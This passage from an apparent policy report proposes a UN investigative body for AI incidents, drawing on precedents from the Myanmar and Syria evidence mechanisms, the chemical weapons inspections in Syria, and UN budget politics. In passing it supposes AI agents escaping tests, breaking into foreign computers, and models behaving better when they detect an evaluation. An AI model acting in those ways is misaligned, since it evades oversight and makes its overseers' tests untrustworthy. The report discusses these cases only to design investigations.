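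The Gambia, a West African state, was suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice and wanted the material for its case. In June 2020 it was asking a US federal court to order Facebook to provide it, under a statute that lets American judges order companies to give evidence to foreign and international tribunals. It asked for 12 categories of documents and communications, and for records of the internal investigation that had led Facebook to remove the accounts. Facebook objected that complying would be too burdensome and would violate the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law that generally prohibits communications companies from disclosing the contents of their users' messages.

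The Myanmar mechanism was separately asking Facebook for evidence. In August 2020 Koumjian complained publicly that the company had material "highly relevant and probative of serious international crimes" but had shared none of it, according to JURIST's *Facebook has not shared evidence of Myanmar crimes* (2020). The Jakarta Post's *Facebook shares data on Myanmar with United Nations investigators* (2020) reported that later that month Facebook said it had given the mechanism data from pages and accounts associated with the military. The timing suggests that the criticism helped, although Facebook may already have been preparing the transfer.

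The Gambia's request took much longer. On 22 September 2021 Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge, ordered Facebook to release much of what The Gambia had asked for. He reasoned that the Act allows a company to disclose content that the company has deleted. Withholding the material, he wrote, would lose a chance to understand "how disinformation begat genocide of the Rohingya". He also thought the Act badly needed updating, as the American Society of International Law noted in its summary of the ruling (ASIL (2021)).

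Facebook challenged the order that October, arguing that the ruling was unprecedented and "renders meaningless the rights of billions of internet users", according to the legal news service Mealey's (2021). The argument was self-interested but reasonable. Platforms also close the accounts of dissidents, sometimes by mistake, and if closing an account ended the legal protection of its messages, a hostile government could try to obtain them in the same way.

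The dispute then depended on whether Facebook's copies of deleted messages were still in "electronic storage", in which case the Act protected them. On 3 December 2021 the district judge, James Boasberg, decided that they were and cancelled the part of the order that required Facebook to release private communications (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*, 2021). Facebook had by then agreed to provide some of the other records. The Gambia asked him to reconsider, disputing who counts as a Facebook "user", but he refused on 3 March 2022 (Mealey's, 2022).

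Six months later, the Myanmar mechanism announced that it had received far more. Koumjian told the Human Rights Council that Facebook had shared "millions of items" from networks of accounts it had taken down for misrepresenting who was behind them, according to The National's *Facebook provided vast amount of Myanmar war crimes information, UN investigator says* (2022). Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, described the disclosure as voluntary and lawful. It said it had given The Gambia only public information, Rappler reported.

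The UN body thus obtained millions of items without any power to compel their release, while The Gambia went to court and lost its claim to the private messages. The law blocked The Gambia from obtaining private communications but left Meta free to share other material with whomever it chose. Meta may also have found it easier to trust a confidential UN investigation than a government that was suing another government. These outcomes therefore don't show that voluntary requests work better than court orders.

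The company's control over the selection is more troubling. Facebook had grouped the accounts by whether they broke its rules against false identities, not by whether they contained evidence of genocide. An officer who incited violence under his real name would fall outside that group. The mechanism could ask for more, but it could not check what Facebook still held, and it had no court to turn to if the company refused.

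An AI body would be even less likely than The Gambia to get help from an American court. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that the statute The Gambia had used covers only governmental or intergovernmental bodies that decide cases. That includes the International Court of Justice but would exclude an Assembly body that only investigated incidents. Such a body would probably need a state with a related lawsuit to request the records, and that state might not be free to pass them on.

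The Stored Communications Act would rarely prevent an AI developer from sharing its safety tests, because they are not users' private messages. People's conversations with a model, however, could raise the same dispute as the Facebook messages. The developer would still decide whether to share the tests, unless its own government required it to. Congress could require American developers to give a UN body specified records after a serious incident, much as Austria and Belgium changed their laws to help the Myanmar mechanism.

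## Sending inspectors at the request of any state

The Syria and Myanmar mechanisms gathered most of their evidence from outside the countries they were investigating. The UN can also send scientists to the scene. Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, any member state can report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts to take samples and interview survivors without the Security Council's approval. The mechanism is the closest precedent for a technical inspection of AI that no permanent member can veto, although its experts need the host government's consent.

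### From "yellow rain" to a permanent procedure

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States accused Lao and Vietnamese forces of using chemical and toxin weapons, and the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. In 1980 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate, by 78 votes to 17 with 36 abstentions. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) reports that none of the accused governments would cooperate and that the investigators reached no firm conclusion. Independent scientists later concluded that the "yellow rain" at the centre of the accusations probably had a natural cause.

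The next investigations went better because Iran, the victim, had asked for them. Between 1984 and 1988, UN experts confirmed repeated chemical attacks on Iran during its war with Iraq. Both superpowers had initially opposed sending experts. The Soviet Union thought that only the Security Council should order investigations, while the United States wanted Iraq to win and preferred to overlook its attacks. As the attacks continued, public pressure wore down this opposition, and in November 1987 the Assembly adopted resolution 42/37 C without a vote.

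The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the First Committee* (1987) asks the Secretary-General to investigate reports from "any Member State" of chemical, biological or toxin weapons use that may violate customary law or the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans these weapons in war. The Secretary-General must "ascertain the facts of the matter" and report to all member states. The following August, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 620* (1988) encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate such reports promptly. This endorsement makes it hard for a permanent member to call the arrangement unlawful, as Russia did with the Syria mechanism.

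| Years | Place | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Laos, Cambodia, Afghanistan | United States | Inconclusive |
| 1984–88 | Iran, Iraq | Iran | Chemical attacks confirmed |
| 1992 | Mozambique | Mozambique | Inconclusive |
| 1992 | Azerbaijan | Armenia, to refute an accusation against it | No evidence of chemical weapons |
| 2013 | Syria | Syria, France, United Kingdom, United States | Chemical weapons use found in five incidents |

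### From a request to a report

The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989) sets out the detailed procedure. Six experts, including one American and one Soviet, wrote it, and the Assembly endorsed it by consensus in 1990. The experts worded every provision as a recommendation, so a state "should" admit inspectors but has no duty to do so.

A government that suspects an attack sends the Secretary-General what it knows, such as the location, the weather, the number of casualties and their symptoms. The Secretary-General judges whether the information is sufficient and credible, consulting experts if necessary, and should decide within 24 hours if possible. The permanent members have no formal say, but they can veto a Secretary-General's reappointment. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar launched some of the Iran investigations despite strong pressure from governments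 not to.

The team should leave within 48 hours of the decision. The Secretary-General's Mechanism has no inspectors of its own, so the Secretary-General picks the team from a roster of specialists nominated by member states. Meanwhile, the UN negotiates with the host government over security, transport and access. The host may send an observer with the team and is entitled to duplicates of the team's samples. If the host refuses entry, the Secretary-General can send the team to a neighbouring country to look for evidence there.

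The team divides its samples into three sets. Each includes uncontaminated control samples that the laboratories cannot tell apart from the real ones, so the team can detect when a laboratory reports nerve agent where there is none. Two laboratories analyse their sets immediately, and a third does so if their results conflict or are inconclusive. The laboratories should already have taken part in calibration studies, which test whether they can identify known and unknown agents.

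Inspectors must maintain a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held each sample since its collection. The final report gives the team's joint conclusions on how far the evidence supports the allegation, and any dissenting opinions.

### Five months to enter Syria

Syria's own government made the first request in 2013. On 20 March it asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to investigate the previous day's rocket attack on Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on "armed terrorist groups". Ban set up a mission on 21 March. France and the United Kingdom then asked for an investigation of Khan al-Asal and two other places.

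The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström took charge of the team on 26 March, and it assembled in The Hague a week later. On 7 April an advance party went to Cyprus, expecting a quick agreement with Damascus, but it waited there until 12 May. Syria had asked about one incident, but the UN insisted that the Secretary-General must consider every credible allegation, according to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013).

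While it waited, the team did some of its work from Turkey. Its members observed the autopsy of a woman who had died after an attack on the Syrian town of Saraqueb in April, and most of the organs sampled showed signs of exposure to sarin, a nerve agent. In late July, Sellström and the UN's disarmament chief went to Damascus and agreed with the Syrian side on how to proceed. The two sides settled the terms in letters on 13 and 14 August. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, 151 days after Syria's request, with permission to stay for 14 days.

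The inspectors lost evidence because of the delay. Fighting kept them away from Khan al-Asal throughout, and after six months soil samples would have proved almost nothing anyway. The government could not find the blood samples it had taken from victims. The inspectors had to rely on interviews and hospital records, from which they concluded that a compound from the organophosphorus family, which includes sarin, had poisoned people there.

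### The Ghouta attack

Early on 21 August, three days after the inspectors arrived, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, an area on the edge of Damascus. Dozens of states asked for an investigation, and Ban told the team to make Ghouta its priority. The UN reached an understanding with the Syrian government on 25 August and made separate arrangements with the armed groups that held the area. Together, these produced a ceasefire of five hours a day from 26 to 29 August.

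On 26 August a sniper fired on the team's convoy, and the team then spent two hours in the suburb of Moadamiyah. On 28 and 29 August it spent five and a half hours in total in Zamalka and Ein Tarma. It collected 30 environmental samples, measured and photographed rockets, and took statements from more than 50 survivors, health workers and rescuers. Its doctors examined 36 survivors who had symptoms of poisoning, and the team obtained blood, urine and hair samples from 34 of them.

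At least one inspector kept the samples in sight or under tamper-proof seal until 31 August, when the team handed them to laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport in front of Syrian representatives. The laboratories found sarin or related chemicals in most of the environmental samples. Ban told the Security Council that 85 per cent of the blood samples had tested positive. On 16 September, 26 days after the attack, the United Nations (2013) published what it called "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin.

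The inspectors returned to Syria in late September to finish the other cases. Governments had reported 16 incidents in all. The team found enough credible information to pursue seven, and concluded that someone had used chemical weapons in five. Russia had given the team a report of sarin in samples from Khan al-Asal, and France had given it a similar report on samples from Saraqueb. The team relied on neither report because it could not verify who had handled the samples. Russia and France backed opposite sides in the war, so applying the same rule to both made the findings harder to dismiss as biased.

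### Who fired the rockets

The inspectors had no authority to investigate who was responsible, as the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported at the time. Ban called the attack a war crime but did not name a culprit. Britain, France and the United States drew their own conclusion, saying the report left "no doubt" that Assad's government had carried out the attack.

This restriction applied to the 2013 mission and is not a permanent rule. The 1989 procedure tells experts to report any information they find about a weapon's origin, and Jakob and colleagues think the general mandate at least implicitly allows experts to identify those responsible. A mission's scope depends on the request and on politics. The narrow mandate in 2013 probably made it easier for Syria to let the team in.

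Responsibility would be harder to leave out of an AI inspection than a chemical weapons inspection. Inspectors can prove that a rocket contained sarin without knowing who launched it, but to explain why an AI agent escaped from a test, they would have to say whose safeguard failed and what instructions the agent had.

### How ready the inspectors are

Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in September 2013, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took over later investigations there. The treaty now covers 193 states, so the Secretary-General's Mechanism matters mainly for biological weapons. As of December 2024, no Secretary-General had used the Mechanism again.

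The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the Secretary-General's Mechanism ready. In July 2026 its roster had 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). The roster's geographical spread is poor. In late 2024 Western states had nominated about two fifths of the experts and half the laboratories, while Latin America and the Caribbean had only one laboratory.

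Many experts on the roster have had little training. UNODA has held seven basic courses since it launched its current programme in 2022, and the latest, in Johannesburg in July 2026, had 16 participants. If the other courses were about the same size, roughly one expert in six has taken one. The training depends on voluntary contributions, including $847,500 from the United Kingdom in March 2026, and on free help from host countries such as South Africa.

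Germany has organised two full rehearsals. In the first, in 2014, small national teams that had already worked together each handled part of the investigation. The organisers dropped that approach as unworkable. In the second, which ended in 2022, the head of mission and a core team formed the groups from individual experts. The evaluation found a need for more people trained in interviewing, communication and media analysis, skills that a roster of microbiologists can easily lack. UNODA scheduled another simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

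### The dispute over biological weapons

The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the veto applies, or ask for a meeting of the treaty's members, who decide by consensus. Russia requested such a meeting in 2022 to consider its accusations against the United States and Ukraine, and the members reached no definite conclusion. The Secretary-General's Mechanism is therefore the only independent way to investigate a suspected biological attack, but no one has used it for that.

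In 2020 Russia tried to change this arrangement with a draft in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The draft called for a review of the 1989 procedure and included a paragraph saying that states should handle biological weapons allegations only under the treaty. Jakob and colleagues argue that this would have sidelined the Secretary-General's Mechanism and let permanent members block investigations. The draft failed by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran voted for the draft but against that paragraph, because it did not want a Security Council it considers dominated by the West to control investigations. Russia proposed the draft again without the paragraph in 2021 and 2022 and lost both times.

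Russia's complaint about the procedure's age had some merit, though experts had updated the technical appendices in 2007. The votes are more worrying for sponsors of an AI body, because a body that escapes the veto is still exposed to a hostile majority, and most states did not vote to defend the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Some non-aligned states also prefer to play down the mechanism in treaty meetings, presumably because they want a binding verification agreement and fear that strengthening the mechanism would reduce the pressure for one. Supporters of a future AI treaty might have the same worry about an Assembly body.

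Biological cases are also scientifically harder. Finding sarin in a rocket is strong evidence of an attack, but many dangerous bacteria and viruses occur naturally. Investigators have to look for anomalies, such as an outbreak in the wrong season or an unusual age group, and then rule out a laboratory accident. Laboratories on the roster have also warned against relying on "black box" automated tests, because a government that dislikes the result can say nobody knows how the test produced it.

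### What an AI body could copy

The Assembly could ask the Secretary-General to set up a similar roster for AI, with security engineers, model testers and interviewers. It would need only a small permanent staff, and governments could start nominating people before they had agreed on anything else. UNODA keeps the names on its roster confidential, partly for security, but an AI roster should be more open because many of the best AI specialists have worked for the companies they might inspect. The UN would need to publish members' financial interests, at least once it had chosen a team.

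The right of any state to make a request is worth copying too. Neither the United States nor China could stop an investigation from opening, and a government accused of letting an AI system attack its neighbours could request one to clear itself, as Armenia did in 1992. But rivals might make false accusations to see a company's secrets. The Secretary-General's Mechanism deals with weak claims by requiring evidence, and the Syria team set aside nine of the 16 allegations it received. The rules for AI could require a request to include the time of the incident, the affected computers and any logs the victim kept.

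The laboratory rules would transfer fairly well to AI. Two testing groups could separately examine the same frozen copy of a model, along with several other models, without knowing which of these were controls with planted faults. A group that missed the planted faults, or reported faults in a sound model, would lose credibility before anyone relied on its results.

### What AI lacks

Chemical inspectors have a simple question to answer, which is whether someone used a weapon banned by the Geneva Protocol. No government claims a right to use sarin, so proof that someone used it is damning in itself. No comparable international rule prohibits a company from losing control of an AI agent. The Assembly could define which incidents count, such as an agent breaking into computers in another country, and the Secretary-General could investigate them even without a ban. But the host government would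 have less to fear from refusing inspectors, since it could say that nobody had broken an international rule.

Physical evidence also gave the inspectors some independence from Syria's government. They scraped soil in Zamalka themselves and found traces of sarin in a woman who had died on her way to a Turkish hospital. AI evidence, by contrast, consists mostly of files on a developer's servers. Every laboratory can receive an identical copy of a file, which is not possible with soil. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can protect the chain of custody, but it cannot show that the developer handed over the right file. The victim would often have the best independent evidence, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

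The hardest part of chemical weapons investigations to copy for AI is agreement on what a test result means. Competent laboratories should agree on whether a blood sample contains sarin, but competent groups can get different results from the same AI model by giving it different instructions or tools. The model may also behave better if it detects the test. In this respect an AI incident is closer to a disease outbreak than to a chemical attack, since investigators would have to tell deliberate misuse from an accident using methods that a hostile government could easily dispute.

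Practice would help, and it can start before anyone has a mandate to inspect. Germany's Robert Koch Institute regularly sends laboratories samples of toxins, bacteria and viruses to check whether the laboratories identify them correctly. AI testing groups could run the same kind of exercise without a developer's permission by using models whose weights anyone can download.

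## Paying for the body

Volunteers and donated training can maintain a roster of inspectors between missions, but an investigative body has to pay salaries every month, store evidence safely and send people abroad, often for a decade or more. The UN's regular budget and voluntary contributions fund the Syria and Myanmar mechanisms, and by 2025 neither mechanism was getting enough from either source.

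### Getting into the regular budget

The Secretary-General proposes a regular budget for each calendar year. A group of 21 financial experts, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, examines the proposal and recommends changes. The Assembly's Fifth Committee, which includes all 193 member states, then negotiates the budget. The full Assembly adopts the result, usually in the last days of December. Any other resolution that needs new money has to go through the same two committees before the Assembly votes on it.

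No state has a veto in the Fifth Committee, but its members have tried since the late 1980s to agree by consensus. A government willing to hold up the whole budget over Christmas may therefore get a few posts removed from an item it dislikes. If consensus fails, the committee decides by simple majority, but the Assembly needs a two-thirds majority on budgetary questions. A coalition with 58 per cent of the votes, like the one behind Russia's AI draft in November 2026, could create a body but not guarantee its funding.

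The Assembly divides the cost among member states on a scale based mainly on national income. For 2025 to 2027 the United States owes 22 per cent, the maximum, and China about 20 per cent. The smallest economies owe 0.001 per cent. An AI body costing $10 million a year would cost the United States $2.2 million, China about $2 million and Tuvalu $100.

In December 2019, when the Syria mechanism was about to receive regular funding for the first time, Russia proposed amendments to remove it from the UN budget altogether. The amendments lost by wide margins in both the Fifth Committee and the full Assembly.

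Smaller cuts, like those to the Afghanistan mechanism, are more likely to pass because they look like ordinary cost-saving. Whatever the motive, they can leave a mechanism with its full mandate but too few staff to carry it out, without any government having to vote openly against an investigation of torture.

### Approved money and actual cash

An approved budget gives the UN permission to spend, but the cash comes from member states, whose payments are due about a month after the bills go out in January. Some pay much later. China's payment for 2024 arrived in the last week of December, too late for most offices to use that year. The United States paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025.

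The UN has small reserves and cannot borrow from banks, so when cash runs short it limits what each office may spend. The rules in force when the 2026 bills went out made the problem worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to member states, even when the money was unspent only because states had never paid it. Secretary-General António Guterres called this cycle "Kafkaesque".

Unpaid contributions reached a record of nearly $1.6 billion at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse" and said that cash for the regular budget could run out by July. The United States, by far the largest debtor, owed that budget about $2.2 billion in early February, including its bill for 2026, and a payment later that month covered less than a tenth of the debt. The Assembly had already cut the 2026 budget to about $3.45 billion, from $3.7 billion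 the year before, which lowers every state's bill but doesn't compel any state to pay.

Withholding money is much less precise than a veto. The United States cannot use it to stop the Assembly from creating an AI body, and would struggle to cut funding to that body alone because the UN pools its cash. But an office can lose a fifth of its cash even if it has done nothing the United States objects to.

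### The Syria mechanism since 2016

The Assembly first funded the Syria mechanism through voluntary contributions. This probably helped the sponsors, who did not have to win a budget fight in the same month as the founding vote, but it left the mechanism dependent on the governments that supported it most. A year later the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to include it in the regular budget, and he has done so since 2020, three years after the founding vote.

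The mechanism's regular funding has not grown since then, although prosecutors send it more requests every year. The Assembly has urged the Secretary-General to propose more money, but IIIM reports that the proposed budget for 2026 was 14.5 per cent below the level approved for 2025 and abolished 12 posts. While another committee was considering the smaller budget, the Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, added to the mechanism's work. In November 2025 it asked the mechanism to give technical support to Syrian officials working on transitional justice.

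Donations did not fill the gap. The trust fund that holds them ran out in 2024, and the mechanism lost 18 donor-funded posts as contracts ended or people resigned. At the end of January 2026, six years after the mechanism entered the regular budget, donors still paid for 16 of its 70 filled posts. The regular budget paid for the other 54, and six more regular-budget posts were vacant.

The shortage has reduced the help prosecutors get. The mechanism has declined some requests for analysis and witness interviews, and it has narrowed some searches of its evidence. Replies take longer on average, which can be damaging when a court has a suspect in custody. Several language posts are empty, so the mechanism relies on outside interpreters, whom it can hire only if member states donate enough. It has also merged its detention and unlawful attacks teams, partly to cope with staff departures.

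The mechanism estimated that in 2026 it would need $7.5 million more than it expected to receive. About $3.5 million of this was for a possible continuing presence in Syria, and the rest was for its other plans. The gap doesn't mean that donors broke promises worth $7.5 million. After eight years of asking for access to Syria, the mechanism began to get it while losing the staff who could have used it.

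### The Myanmar mechanism in 2025

In 2025 the Myanmar mechanism (IIMM) had an approved regular budget of about $15 million but was allowed to spend only $11 million, or 73 per cent. According to IIMM, the cash crisis and the UN's austerity measures affected recruitment, essential consultants, investigators' travel, training and computer equipment. An office can cut these costs quickly without dismissing anyone, but much of its investigative work depends on them.

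A second cut, for 2026, required the mechanism to reduce its regular-budget staff positions by 20 per cent under the UN80 Initiative, the Secretary-General's programme of savings and reform. This does more lasting damage than a cash shortage, because a mechanism can fill a vacant post once states pay their bills but would have to persuade the Fifth Committee to restore an abolished one.

Donors were withdrawing at the same time. DVB's *UN investigation seeking justice for Rohingya who fled Myanmar hit by cost-cutting* carries an August 2025 Reuters interview with Nicholas Koumjian, the mechanism's head. A confidential document put the shortfall in voluntary grants at nearly $9 million over the next two years, which a spokesperson later revised to $6.2 million. Koumjian said the Trump administration was ending two of its three grants. The US government had earlier reported giving $3 million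 for open-source evidence and witness protection.

The losses had already stopped the mechanism's protection and counselling services for witnesses, which can include help for people whose lives are in danger. The mechanism assesses the risks before investigators contact witnesses, coordinates protection with governments and refers people for medical and psychological care. It cannot provide bodyguards or let anyone into a country. It carried out more than 220 risk assessments in the year to June 2025, and the number of people needing continuing support was rising every year.

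Koumjian also warned that, without new money by the end of 2025, the mechanism would have to stop an open-source project and another on sexual violence and crimes against children. He expected the loss of capacity to affect convictions.

The revised gap in donations is $3.1 million a year, less than the $4 million missing from the regular budget in 2025. Yet it threatened to close whole services, because donors had paid for particular projects. A manager with 27 per cent less to spend can try to protect the most important work, but when an earmarked grant ends, the manager can save its project only by taking money from something else.

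### Who pays for the AI panel

The AI panel has no comparable budget that could be cut. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to arrange staff support for the panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates". In UN language, this means no new money from the regular budget, so existing staff take on the extra work or agencies lend people. The panel's secretariat includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

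This made the resolution easier to adopt, since no government had to agree to pay more. It also means the panel competes with those employees' other duties for their time. An agency that is cutting staff could decide it needs them back.

Donors are meant to help cover the rest, including travel to meetings for people from developing countries. Contributions must be public "in the interest of full transparency". The Assembly limited how many panel members could share an employer, but it did not limit how much one donor could give or bar donations from companies whose products the panel assesses.

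The panel's July 2026 report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the fund paid for a few flights or a large part of the panel's work. Publishing the names may satisfy the wording of the resolution, but it does not make the funding fully transparent.

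Omidyar's investments make the missing figures more important. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by The Guardian quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American news organisation. The disclosure did not give the size of the investment. Anthropic is one of the frontier developers whose systems the panel has to assess.

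In September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published a broader accusation. Its article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. That is a significant admission, but it shows only that someone had a reason to be partial, not that this changed a finding.

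Before the article appeared, the United Nations and co-chair Maria Ressa had described safeguards such as members' disclosures of interest. These help protect against a biased member or an interfering official, but they don't address what a donor may own or how much it may give.

Some evidence suggests that donors did not buy a favorable report. The panel wrote that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, a finding that an investor in those developers would not want to fund. Tucker and colleagues object that the report pays more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. But they link this emphasis to the research interests of prominent members, whose integrity they do not doubt, rather than to the donors.

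A donor's influence would be hard to spot from a report's conclusions alone. A shareholder in a frontier developer might gain from a report that played down the risks, but also from one that emphasised dangers only large, well-funded companies could afford to manage. Knowing how much a donor gave, and on what conditions, would help readers judge how much influence the donor could have had.

Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing how much each donor gives and on what conditions, and setting up a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. They also want the panel to use pooled or ring-fenced contributions. In a pooled fund, the panel spends all donations from one account according to its own plan, so no donor can say it paid for a particular chapter. A donor supplying most of the fund could still threaten to withdraw, but a limit on each donor's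 share would reduce that danger.

An investigative body would need stricter rules than the panel, because its findings could damage a named company and help its competitors. It should refuse money from frontier developers and from anyone with a large stake in them. The rule should also cover free computing time and borrowed engineers, which AI companies can offer more easily than a foreign ministry can.

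A ban on every donor with AI shares would go too far. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns part of most large listed companies, so the ban would exclude the Norwegian government. Philanthropic funding for AI work also tends to come from technology fortunes. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, discloses that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network. A sensible rule would bar donors whose stakes exceed a set size and require donors to disclose smaller ones.

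### A small AI investigative body, with costs

The Myanmar and Syria mechanisms, which both work from Geneva and do the same kind of work, provide a basis for estimating what an AI body would cost. Dividing the Myanmar mechanism's $15 million budget by the Syria mechanism's 60 regular-budget posts gives $250,000 per post, which covers pay, travel, offices and equipment. This estimate is crude because the numbers come from different bodies and different years, but it is good enough for a first plan.

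Suppose the Assembly creates a body with 20 posts: a head, six investigators, six model testers and security engineers, three lawyers, two specialists in storing evidence and two administrators. At $250,000 each, the posts would cost $5 million a year. The other amounts in the table are assumptions.

| Item | Source of money | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 posts, with travel and offices | Regular budget | $5 million |
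| Computing and secure storage | Regular budget | $1 million |
| Outside laboratories to repeat model tests | One donor | $1.5 million |
| Legal help and protection for whistleblowers | The same donor | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $8 million |

The United States would owe $1.32 million of the $6 million from the regular budget, and China $1.2 million. A state on the minimum rate would owe $60. Cost is therefore a weak reason for any government to oppose the body, though a government that dislikes it for other reasons may well cite the cost.

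The estimate may be too low for technical staff. If pay accounts for four fifths of the cost of a post, the average employee would cost the UN $200,000 a year, including pension and other benefits. Frontier developers pay experienced engineers several times that. The body could hire people who care more about the work than the salary and call on a roster of outside experts when an incident happens, but it should not expect to keep six leading specialists for long.

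Suppose the body suffers one of the two losses that hit the Myanmar mechanism. Either the UN releases only 73 per cent of the body's regular budget, or the body's only donor leaves.

| | 27% cash shortfall | Donor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost | $1.62 million | $2 million |
| Share of total funding | 20% | 25% |
| What suffers first | Recruitment, travel, computing | Repeat tests and help for whistleblowers |
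| What would restore the money | States paying their bills | Finding another donor |

The head of the body would have to choose among unpleasant ways to cover the cash shortfall. Leaving eight of the 20 posts vacant all year would save $1.6 million, almost the entire shortfall. Paying all 20 people would use $4 million of the remaining $4.38 million. That would leave $380,000 for travel, offices, computing and storage, for which the plan allowed $2 million, so the investigators could barely investigate. In practice, the head would probably leave a few posts empty, cancel some travel and test fewer models.

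Losing the donor would cost slightly more but leave all 20 posts intact. Investigators could still interview people and examine files, but they could no longer pay a second laboratory to repeat their tests. A developer could then more easily dismiss the results as one group's mistake. Worse, an employee who had handed over a company's safety records might lose legal help halfway through a lawsuit, and potential witnesses at other companies would hear about it and might decide not to come forward.

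For that reason, help for whistleblowers should come from the regular budget, even though this would raise the body's request to $6.5 million. Donors could pay for work that the body can postpone, such as training or research into new testing methods. The regular budget can also run short of cash, but the body's head can then fund help for whistleblowers first.

The body would also need a reserve. It could not easily build one from the regular budget if unspent money had to go back to member states, but a trust fund can carry over donations. In the original plan, a reserve of $2 million would cover either loss for a year, but not both, which total $3.62 million, or 45 per cent of the body's funding.

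Both could easily happen in the same year, because they can have the same cause. In 2025 the United States paid nothing towards the regular budget and was ending grants to the Myanmar mechanism. An AI body with the United States as its main donor would rely on the same government for both regular budget funding and donations, and that government rejects global governance of AI. The body would be safer with several medium-sized donors, none of which pays a large share of the regular budget or hosts a frontier developer.

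## Turning findings into consequences

Even a fully funded mechanism cannot punish anyone. "We're not a court, we're not police," Nicholas Koumjian, the head of the Myanmar mechanism, told reporters in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The mechanism's evidence has an effect only when a prosecutor, court or government uses it.

### Syrian evidence in national courts

By 31 January 2026, the Syria mechanism had received 544 requests for assistance from courts and prosecutors in 17 jurisdictions. IIIM reports that the requests concerned 362 separate investigations and prosecutions, and that it had assisted with 259 of them (about 72 per cent). A fifth of the requests had arrived in the previous twelve months.

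These numbers show that prosecutors want the mechanism's help, but they don't measure how much difference the help makes. Assistance can range from a single database search to finding witnesses, interviewing them and arranging for them to testify. The mechanism has also provided expert testimony. The other 103 cases are not necessarily failures, since the mechanism may have held nothing relevant to some of them.

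The mechanism can name a case only with permission. The cases it has named include 11 that ended in convictions in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Sweden's first convictions for genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority that Islamic State enslaved, are among them.

It also supported the investigations that led French judges to issue arrest warrants for Bashar al-Assad. One of those investigations concerns the 2012 shelling in Homs that killed the journalists Marie Colvin and Rémi Ochlik. But Russia gave Assad asylum when he fled Syria in December 2024, and French police cannot arrest him in Russia.

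### A conviction in Frankfurt

The convictions the mechanism says it supported include that of Alaa M., a Syrian doctor. In 2011 and 2012 he tortured detainees whom Assad's security forces had brought to military hospitals. He moved to Germany in 2015 and worked as a doctor there until police arrested him in 2020. At his trial, which opened in January 2022, former detainees and colleagues described what had happened in the hospitals. In June 2025 the judges convicted him of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life in prison.

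The IIIM lists the case but doesn't say what it supplied. In a typical case, it might give prosecutors documents, an analysis of how the detention system worked, or contact details for witnesses. Such evidence can help show that a beating was a crime against humanity because it was part of a systematic attack on civilians. A single victim can rarely prove that connection.

Much of the outcome had nothing to do with the mechanism. Alaa M. had chosen to live in Germany, whose courts can try crimes against humanity committed anywhere. German police arrested him, prosecutors built the case, and survivors were willing to face him in court. Outsiders have no breakdown of the mechanism's help, so they can't tell whether the prosecution would have failed without it. This secrecy protects witnesses but makes it harder for the mechanism to show the governments that fund it what their money achieves.

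### The genocide judgment against Myanmar

The Myanmar mechanism's evidence has had its greatest effect in a case between two states. The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019, on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The Human Rights Council had designed the mechanism mainly to help criminal trials, so in June 2020 the Council called on it to also cooperate with the Court.

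IIMM's *ICJ*, the mechanism's page on the case, lists what it gave to both sides: nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements, two notes of meetings with military defectors and a sworn statement by Koumjian. One of the reports covers the weapons of the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), an armed group whose attacks were Myanmar's main justification for its operations. Sharing evidence that might help the defence made it harder to portray the mechanism as an investigator working for The Gambia.

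Myanmar still tried to discredit UN evidence at the hearings in January 2026. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (Adnan, 2026) describes Myanmar's argument that a report does not deserve weight just because it comes from the UN, and that judges should look at its sources, method and quality, and at the investigators' access. That is a fair test in general, but Myanmar had refused them access. It also objected that The Gambia had submitted only a few of the mechanism's witness statements.

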